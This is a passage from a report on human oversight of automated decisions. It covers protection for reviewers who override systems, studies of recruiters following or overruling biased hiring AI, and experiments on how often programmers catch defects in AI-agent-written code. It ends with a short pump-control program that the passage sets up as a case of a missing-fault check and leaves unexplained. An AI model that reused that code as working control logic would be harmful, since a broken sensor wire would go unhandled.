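### Protection for people who override

Formal authority to override a system is of little use to a reviewer who expects trouble for using it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes advisers who were formally allowed to override a system's classifications. Excessive workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often stopped them from doing so.

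In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The AI Act requires "support" for overseers but doesn't mention reprisals in the articles on oversight. The GDPR forbids companies to dismiss or penalise their data protection officers for doing their job, but doesn't give the same protection to a recruiter who reviews a score. EU whistleblowing law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it doesn't obviously protect a recruiter who puts a low-scoring candidate through to interview, because that isn't reporting a breach. The only overseers with explicit protection are those who oversee automated systems that manage platform workers, under the Platform Work Directive.

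The April version of SB 1011 went further than most of these rules. It would have let reviewers reject an output "without adverse consequence" and barred utilities from using performance metrics that made rejection impractical. That would have ruled out, for example, a target of 20 approvals an hour if a proper rejection took half an hour to write up.

Protecting every override would cause problems. A recruiter might override the tool only for people from their old university, and an engineer might reject every change that looks unfamiliar. Both would have a high false override rate, and their employers need to be able to act on it. A workable rule could protect any override that the reviewer made in good faith and gave a reason for, even if it turned out to be wrong, while letting the employer act on a pattern of careless or discriminatory ones. Employers should probably ask for reasons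 for some approvals too, because if only overrides require an explanation, a tired reviewer can avoid the extra work by approving.

### Does expertise help?

All these rules assume that a competent reviewer will catch more faults. The evidence supports this only in part.

The 2023 mammogram experiment by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. When the supposed AI suggestion was right, all the groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, which is when review matters most, inexperienced radiologists rated about 20% correctly and very experienced ones about 46%. Experience helped, but even specialists with years of training in the task did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. There is little reason to expect an afternoon's course to help a recruiter as much as experience helped these radiologists.

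Results for code are less encouraging. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems. The application was written by people and was not control software, so a pump engineer reviewing a pump program might do better.

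Training people to be wary has a mixed record as well. In 2019 the ICO advised giving reviewers a healthy scepticism and a sense of how often the system is wrong. But *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of decades of research, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The ICO's advice is still worth following, because knowing that the tool misreads two-column CVs gives a recruiter something specific to look for, which is much more useful than a general warning to stay alert.

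Expertise is therefore a good reason to prefer one reviewer to another, but it doesn't show that the reviewer will catch most faults. None of the rules in the table requires an organisation to measure how many its reviewers catch. An employer could slip 20 applications with known scoring mistakes into a recruiter's pile and count how many the recruiter corrects. The result would be better evidence of competence than a certificate.

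### Could another AI be the reviewer?

Under nearly all the rules on human review, an AI can't be the reviewer. The AI Act gives oversight to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. The British and Californian tests depend on human involvement, and both of California's infrastructure bills called for human approval. The Home Office requires people to approve AI-assisted code, and OpenAI and Anthropic require human review by contract. An employer therefore can't get around Article 22 of the GDPR by having a second AI check the first one's rejections, even if the second is more accurate than the employer's recruiters.

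The engineering standards leave more room for automated review. DO-178C normally requires someone other than the developer to verify the work, but it allows a tool to do the equivalent. In principle, an AI could take over a required check if the developers managed to qualify it. IEC 61508 sets looser requirements for tools that can only miss a fault than for tools that can introduce one. The looser requirements would apply to an AI that only comments on a pump program, but not to one that also corrects it. People still carry out the functional safety assessment, whichever tools they use.

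These standards define independence by people's responsibilities and, at the higher levels, by who manages them. That definition doesn't work well for AI. A second copy of the model that wrote the program has no deadline or bonus to influence its review, but it may well make the same mistake about the sensor. A model from another company might make different mistakes, though two companies can train on much of the same data. If regulators ever accept AI reviewers, they will need to know how often the system that writes the code and the system that reviews it fail on the same cases.

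For now, an AI can help a human reviewer without replacing one. In 2025, GitHub's AI reviewer could comment on a change, but its comments did not count towards the approvals a team required. A recruiter could use a second AI to find which low-scoring applications most deserve another look, and then read them. But if the recruiter rejected the rest because both systems agreed, the ICO would presumably consider those rejections solely automated.

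## Do reviewers correct biased or mistaken hiring recommendations?

Recruiters who review a hiring tool's recommendations can accept bad ones or override good ones, and research has found plenty of both errors. Reviewers often carry an AI's bias into their own decisions, sometimes correct part of it, and tend to make hiring worse when they overrule a sound prediction.

These questions are hard to study because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. To tell good recommendations from bad ones, researchers have instead used equally qualified applicants, scores on simple tasks and how long new hires stayed. Each method limits what the results can show.

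### Copying a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four all had men's names and were about equally qualified, according to earlier ratings of their work histories. The fifth plainly lacked the right experience. Anyone who passed over the fifth applicant had to choose either two white applicants and one non-white applicant, or the reverse.

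Participants did this four times, for different jobs. They had no AI the first time. In the other three rounds, which came in random order, the AI either treated both groups equally, showed a moderate racial bias, or recommended every applicant of one race and none of the other. The researchers simulated the AI, but they based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked CVs. For some participants this bias favoured white applicants, as it had in the models' rankings, and for others it was reversed.

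The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white applicants. The high-status jobs included nurse practitioner and construction manager, and the low-status ones included housekeeper and usher.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Equal | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% | 70% |
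| Only white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI was moderately biased, they copied its bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, for example, the AI favoured white applicants about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI was severely biased, they resisted slightly, going against it in 9% to 15% of cases.

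The participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, though, because the four serious applicants were equally qualified. Many people may have used the recommendation to break a tie. The experiment doesn't show that they would have picked a clearly worse applicant on an AI's recommendation. But employers often have to choose between similar applicants, and a tool that breaks every tie the same way can exclude a lot of people.

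The participants were also not professional recruiters, though those who said they had hiring experience were about as easily swayed as the others. The participants had about a minute for each serious CV, a limit the researchers set to match the time pressure of real screening.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test. It measures how quickly someone links one idea with another, such as a racial group with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Some participants took the test before choosing applicants and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first seemed to match race to job status less often. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black and Hispanic applicants was about 13% higher.

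This result is weak. The 13% is a trend, and none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant. The effect also appeared across all kinds of recommendation together, so it doesn't show that the test helped anyone resist a biased AI. In the comparison between white and Asian applicants, the main change was that people became less likely to choose Asian applicants for low-status jobs, which doesn't clearly benefit them. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. A larger experiment would be worth running before an employer relied on this kind of training.

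### Following fair and unfair advice alike

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a larger experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. The HR half chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

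The "applicants" were real people who had spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. HR professionals earned more if the applicant they hired had got more sums right. The researchers could therefore check whether the AI's advice was worth following, which is rarely possible in real hiring.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 chose without AI. Another 474 had a "fair" AI, which graded applicants on age, education, income and an interview score. The remaining 477 had an AI that also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned the last group that relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

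The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by doing what the AI recommended. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is good. It is roughly the opposite of automation bias. In the error formula given earlier, these reviewers had a high false override rate.

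The experiment doesn't establish why the warning had so little effect, but the way people were paid may be one reason. They earned money for choosing applicants who were good at sums and nothing for being fair, so the fair AI offered them no advantage. They also never found out whether either AI had been right.

Interviews with 13 of the participants are consistent with this result. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a whole profession, but recruiters with this attitude would probably tolerate a biased tool if they thought it found good workers.

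Even though people followed the AI so loosely, it changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI, it became a preference for men.

The fair AI did not reduce the bias over nationality. The most likely explanation is that people cared more about nationality than about gender. When asked beforehand what mattered to them, they rated gender the least important of the six characteristics, and they tended to prefer applicants from their own country. The fair AI ignored nationality, so it gave recruiters no particular reason to stop caring about it. Advice based on other characteristics may override a weak preference more easily than a strong one.

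Adding up numbers for five minutes is unlike most jobs, and the professionals knew only six things about each applicant. The stakes were also low, since HR participants earned about €6 on average. Still, these experienced professionals were no more careful with an AI they knew was discriminatory. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

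### Recruiters on a Danish job site

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, have done better. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The recruiters looked through the AI's list for 37,070 of these and skipped it for the other 21,695. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

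Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a figure similar to the impact ratio in New York City's bias audits. They divided the share of women selected by the share of men selected, counting everyone whose CV was available that month. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to be selected.

| Candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no review | 0.699 |
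| People whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list and searching for themselves | 0.813 |
| People whom recruiters found by searching after they had looked at the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone whom recruiters contacted when they used both the list and their own searches | 0.854 |

The fairest way to judge the review is to compare the AI's recommendations with the people recruiters contacted from the same lists. For vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791. Review closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the AI's recommendations and equal treatment, but women still fared worse than when recruiters ignored the AI.

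Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining AI with human searching gives the fairest results. This is less certain because recruiters chose when to look at the list, based partly on how difficult the vacancy seemed and on its industry. The vacancies where they used the AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected the ratio.

Attention may partly explain why these recruiters corrected some of the imbalance, whereas Wilson's participants copied it. Among the recommended candidates whose summaries the recruiters saw, the ratio was 0.650. It rose to 0.743 for the people whose CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted. The recruiters also had much more freedom. They could pick about 20 people from a list of 100, or reject the whole list and search for others, while Wilson's participants had to choose three from five.

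Another possible reason is that the recruiters knew less about candidates' gender than the people whose choices helped train the AI. Jobindex's search results used to show candidates' names and photos, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI learned its bias from that period. The results now omit names, photos and gender. If this explanation is right, the recruiters' advantage came partly from a change to the website, and a company that still displays names and photos shouldn't expect the same result. Wilson's participants, by contrast, saw names and memberships of ethnic associations on every CV.

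The ratio is a rough measure of fairness, because it counts people who were not qualified for a particular vacancy. If a site has many vacancies for electricians and most electricians are men, the ratio will fall below 1 even if recruiters treat everyone alike. But the mix of jobs can't explain everything, because in childcare, where women made up 64% of the CVs, they were only 0.73 times as likely as men to hear from a recruiter. Kaya and Bogers did not break down the effect of reviewing the AI's list by type of job, so it's unclear for which jobs the recruiters helped most.

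Jobindex also doesn't know who eventually got the jobs. Recruiters with more balanced lists received slightly more positive replies from candidates, though the relationship was very weak. There is no sign here that fairness made it harder to find interested candidates. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the results come from one company in one country.

### Overriding a sound recommendation

A recruiter may overrule a tool because they have information it lacks, or because they are mistaken. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) examined which was more common at 15 companies that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work, and rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Like many AI tools, it based its ratings on statistical patterns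 in how earlier workers had performed. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

After a company introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer than before. This mattered to the companies because workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half of them left within about three months.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how 445 managers used the ratings. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The managers who made the most exceptions hired workers who left sooner, whereas they should have ended up with better workers if they had made exceptions only because they had better information. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the people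 hired stayed for 6% to 7% less time, or about six days less in a typical job of 99 days. Between managers who made very few exceptions and those who made a great many, the difference in how long workers stayed was about 15%.

To check whether managers made exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over at first and hired later. Passed-over green applicants stayed in the job about 14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the red ones. When a yellow applicant had been hired ahead of a green one, the difference was only about 4% and could have been chance. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work. Where the companies recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers who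 made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The companies' records don't show who received a job offer, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The pattern still held when the analysis included only months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. A more important limit is that the jobs were simple and repetitive, and the managers who did the hiring generally didn't supervise the people they hired. An engineer choosing a colleague may have much better reasons to disagree with a test.

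These results complicate the legal advice in earlier sections. European judges and regulators look for signs that a person really considered each case, and a record of frequent overrides is good evidence of that. The managers in these companies clearly weren't rubber-stamping and could easily have produced such a record, but their employers would probably have had more stable workforces if the managers had overruled the test less often.

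### Visible bias and the reviewer's own preferences

Reviewers are more likely to correct a bias if they can see it. Wilson and colleagues asked participants afterwards how important the AI's recommendations had been to them. Among those who said "not important", choices shifted by only 4% on average when the severely biased AI followed a familiar stereotype, recommending white applicants for high-status jobs and non-white applicants for low-status ones. Their choices shifted by 49% when the AI did the reverse.

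The bias was equally severe in both cases. Participants seem to have recognised and discounted the familiar kind, but to have been influenced by the unfamiliar kind without realising it. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) in which people relied less on an AI once they noticed it was biased.

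Noticing a bias may well affect reviewers differently from being told about one, since the Joint Research Centre's explicit warning had no such effect. But bias is hard to notice in ordinary hiring, where it may show only across many decisions. Wilson's participants saw each kind of AI only once, and a recruiter who reviews one applicant at a time has a similarly limited view.

Even a reviewer who sees the AI's bias may have preferences of their own. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often. This effect was equally strong with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI. That is somewhat reassuring, because the researchers had worried that prejudiced people might use a fair AI's grades to discriminate more precisely. But it also means that an employer can remove the bias from its tool without reducing the bias of its reviewers.

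### Evidence the AI doesn't have

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals and the discriminatory AI had the same six facts about each applicant. The professionals had no extra knowledge to justify disagreeing with the AI, so it isn't surprising that their disagreements cost money. In interviews, the participants said their strength lay in judging an applicant's particular situation and qualities that are hard to put into numbers, which they had no chance to do in the experiment.

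A much larger trial shows how recruiters weigh different kinds of evidence. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Across about 70,000 applications, they randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Applicants also took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

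Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a relative difference of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and stay in it for at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to still be working there a month later, so the recruiters don't seem to have simply lowered their standards. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

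Recruiters gave less weight to the interview score, and more to the language test, when the AI had done the interview. A clearly better interview score (one standard deviation higher) raised the chance of an offer by about nine percentage points after a recruiter's interview, but only about four after the AI's. For the language test, the increase was about 11 points after a recruiter's interview and 14 after the AI's. These gaps shrank, but did not disappear, when the researchers accounted for differences between recruiters, vacancies and applicants.

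Recruiters may have distrusted the AI's interviews and so relied more on the test, which didn't involve the AI. Or they may have given less weight to interviews they hadn't taken part in. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because recruiters in the human group reviewed only the interviews they had done themselves. In either case, recruiters could rely more on the test only because they had its results.

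The trial provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch errors, though people sometimes take it as proof that AI and human review work well together. The AI collected information but made no recommendations for the recruiters to override. The trial also covered only one company and one kind of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position with the company after the research was finished, though the company had no part in the analysis.

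Extra evidence doesn't guarantee better decisions either. The managers in Hoffman's research had interviews and CVs as well as test ratings, and their exceptions still turned out badly. An interviewer may like an applicant for reasons unrelated to the job. A reviewer needs evidence that predicts performance and that the tool has not already used, such as a short sample of the applicant's work.

### When the AI is usually right

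Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a reason to doubt that buying a more accurate tool would solve the problem. The paper starts with a simple model of a recruiter who can either accept the AI's assessment of an applicant or make an effort to find out the truth.

Suppose this recruiter thinks checking isn't worth the effort when the AI's chance of being wrong is below 10%. If that chance is 20%, the recruiter checks and gets the right answer. If the AI improves and the chance falls to 5%, the recruiter stops checking and makes a mistake one time in 20. Only a perfect AI would bring mistakes back to zero. The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which is generous to recruiters, but even if checking sometimes failed, a better AI could still lead to worse decisions by making recruiters stop checking.

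Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. The applications came from a dataset that included people's measured math ability. Recruiters had to judge applicants on that ability alone, so each decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a very good one, a less good one or none, and told them which they had.

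Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort and improved with practice.

More experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. Their own judgement helped them improve on the weaker AI's advice. With better AI, they did worse than inexperienced colleagues, and relying on their own judgement put them at a disadvantage when the AI was perfect. An employer that assigns its most senior recruiters to check an excellent tool may therefore be wasting their time, and might even be making its hiring decisions worse.

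This doesn't mean that employers should buy bad tools. Mathematical ability is only a small part of what makes someone a good software engineer, and an experienced recruiter would have more to contribute when filling a real vacancy. But an employer can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors after the tool improves. Suppose a tool gets 200 of 1,000 applications wrong, and a wary recruiter catches half of these errors, leaving 100. The employer then buys a better tool that gets only 120 wrong, but the recruiter comes to trust it and catches only one error in ten. That leaves 108 errors, eight more than with the old tool.

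## Do reviewers find the faults in AI-written code?

How well people review code is easier to measure than how well they review job applicants, because researchers can plant a fault in a program and see whether a reviewer finds it. Experiments like this show that reviewers miss many faults, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. In one from October 2026, programmers working with an AI agent found and fixed 39% of the defects that had got past automated checks. A search found no similar experiments on the controllers that run pumps and other industrial equipment, so the evidence for critical infrastructure is indirect.

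### What reviewers catch in human-written code

Code review began as a formal process with checklists and face-to-face meetings, as Krutauz, Dey and colleagues recount in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). Most teams now use a lighter process in which a colleague reads the change on a screen and leaves comments. They also use reviews to discuss problems and share knowledge. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 15% of the changes resulting from code reviews affected what the program did. The rest improved things like structure and documentation. A review can therefore produce many useful comments and still miss a fault.

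Reviewers who read slowly seem to catch more. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that developers at one organisation found 14% of the defects when they checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour, while their colleagues found 68% reading at just over 200. The forty-line pump program described earlier would take about three and a half minutes to review at the faster speed and 12 minutes at the slower one. This wasn't an experiment, though, and the colleagues hadn't written the code they were checking, so reading speed may not explain the whole difference.

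In a long change, a fault's position can also affect whether reviewers find it. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and found that reviewers commented more on the files they saw first. The researchers then ran an experiment that varied the position of the faulty file. The odds of finding one type of defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of all reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, only about a quarter would find it in the last. Position made no difference for another type of defect.

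*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports an experiment with 28 developers in which breaking a large change into smaller ones reduced the number of false reports but didn't help reviewers find more defects. It may still be worth doing, because false reports waste the code author's time.

The developers in Edmundson's study, mentioned earlier, all missed some security flaws even though they were looking for them. Such flaws are even easier to miss when reviewers aren't looking for them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes experiments in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability, but many more found it when told there was one. Having several reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, requires several people to approve every change, yet *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed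 during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects that had escaped review. Reviewers caught many others, so this count alone doesn't give a detection rate.

It is harder to tell how much review improves finished software. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) links inexperienced reviewers, long queues and fast checking to more defects after release. But when Krutauz and colleagues analysed data from Google Chrome and Qt, a toolkit for building applications, these relationships depended heavily on which variables their statistical models included. Models that left out review explained the defects as well or better. The size of a component and its history of defects mattered more. Chrome's developers have to review every change, so the data can't show what would happen without review. But the results suggest that a manager can't judge the quality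 of review by counting reviewers or comments.

### When an agent's code passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automated check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned all the participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't prove the code correct.

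Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. They recognised four more but failed to fix them. Reviewers who only had to reject faulty code might therefore have stopped 32 of the 71, or 45%.

Participants nearly always did more than the required check, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. Often the extra work could not have revealed the defect.

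| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a well-chosen test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

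One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone who tested a cancelled charge would have seen the right answer. To expose the defect, a reviewer had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. Asking the agent to "check the code" left the agent to decide what might be wrong, even though it looked like verification.

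Participants also had little sense of when they had missed a defect. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

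More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they are more encouraging about expertise than Edmundson's results. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who regularly hand work to an agent may not be learning much about how to check it.

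After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better tests and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The last figure comes from just six people, but it fits with Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters with a more accurate AI put less effort into checking it.

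The overall rate of 39% depends a lot on the defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The participants were also checking work they had just asked for, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes. An independent reviewer at a water utility might be more careful. On the other hand, each task involved a single short function, and a real change may involve dozens.

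Programmers did no better at judging AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at a given point, such as "the water level is never negative". Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. That corresponds roughly to a detection rate of 49% and a false override rate of 26%. By the earlier formula, reviewers with those rates would reduce errors only if more than about a third of the assertions were wrong.

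### Security flaws in AI-written code

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found that all seven popular language models it tested wrote code with vulnerabilities, most of them of critical or high severity. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Simple code is normally easier to review, so a reviewer might understandably mistake that simplicity for a sign that the code is safe.

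The way people work with an agent seems to matter too. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which records how people use coding agents in their own projects, an automated scanner flagged vulnerabilities about 3.8 times as often in changes where people let the agent write nearly everything as in changes they wrote themselves. When people and agents wrote the code together, the rate was only slightly higher than for people alone. People may choose to write code themselves when security matters most, so the figures don't prove that closer involvement prevents flaws. Scanners also raise false alarms and miss some real problems.

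AI-written code can have fewer faults of some kinds than human code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), 0.9% of agents' changes appeared to contain a password or similar secret written directly into the code, compared with 2.2% of human changes. But the rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for two other agents. A reviewer who knows the faults typical of one agent could look in the wrong places after the company switches to another.

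None of this research measured how many of the security flaws human reviewers would have caught. The best evidence on that still comes from studies of human-written code.

### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

The UK Home Office requires engineers to label AI-assisted changes. Two experiments from 2026 give little evidence that a label makes reviewers more careful.

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts. But their eyes moved over it in much the same way, which suggests that they didn't read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but chose not to count how many the reviewers found,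 so it's unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code with varying labels. Telling them that the code's author had used AI changed neither their ratings nor the number of comments they left. But they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when told that its author was senior. Colleagues may therefore be too generous about the quality of agent-written code that a senior engineer submits, although seniority didn't affect how many comments they left.

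Nearly all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, so the label may have seemed unremarkable to them. Some may not have noticed it. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers did rate AI-assisted engineers as less competent, but the effect came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. As AI use becomes universal, labels will probably influence reviewers less.

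The Microsoft experiment also didn't measure how many bugs people found, but its procedure provides a hint. Three of the four pieces of code contained bugs, but some participants left no comments even on these, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the experiment. The participants were experienced reviewers, but they knew that nobody would ever run the code.

### What happens in real projects

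Outside the laboratory, researchers can see whether a project accepted a change but can rarely tell whether the change was faulty. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 changes by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, of which the projects accepted 6,774 (61%). Another study, summarised in *VeeReview* (2026), found that projects rejected 46% of the fixes agents proposed.

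A high rejection rate doesn't mean that reviewers are catching faults. According to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), many rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the change, someone had already submitted the same thing, or automated tests failed. Projects accepted larger changes less often, perhaps because reviewers found more faults in them or because nobody wanted to read them. A separate analysis of rejected changes with review comments found that most did not work properly. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 changes by people and agents and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictor of acceptance. That is reasonable if good contributors write good code, but it could also mean that reviewers judge the contributor more than the code.

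The amount of review varies considerably between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, changes by GitHub's agent, Copilot, received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those by two other agents typically got one or two quick ones. People go back and forth 11.8% more often when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). The extra rounds may mean that reviewers are finding problems, or that agents need more attempts to fix them. These records can't show whether AI-written changes make reviewers tired or too trusting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) called in October for controlled studies of that question.

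In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research group METR tested whether maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would accept AI-written code that had passed automated tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

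Some of the objections were about style, but others were that the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so human reviewers can notice functional faults that tests miss. METR didn't plant any faults, so it can't say how many the maintainers overlooked. Reviewers also disagree about what good code is. Maintainers approved 68% of the changes that somebody in the same project had once approved, though they usually thought the rest needed only a little more work.

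The agents had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, which a human contributor could normally do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Current models may well write better code, but the remaining faults would not necessarily be easier to find.

### A broken sensor wire

A fault is especially hard to find when it consists of something missing. Suppose a utility asks an agent for a program that starts a pump when the water in a 5-metre tank falls below 3 metres and stops it at 4.2. The level sensor sends an electric current of 4 milliamps when the tank is empty and 20 when it is full. The agent writes:

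```
level := (current - 4.0) / 16.0 * 5.0;
IF level < 0.0 THEN level := 0.0; END_IF;
IF level < 3.0 THEN pump := TRUE; END_IF;
IF level >= 4.2 THEN pump := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The first line converts the current into metres. The second replaces any negative level with zero, since a tank's water level can't be negative. The last two lines do what the utility asked. The program is short and clear, and it passes tests at 2.9, 3.5 and 4.2 metres, as well as a test that a negative level becomes zero.

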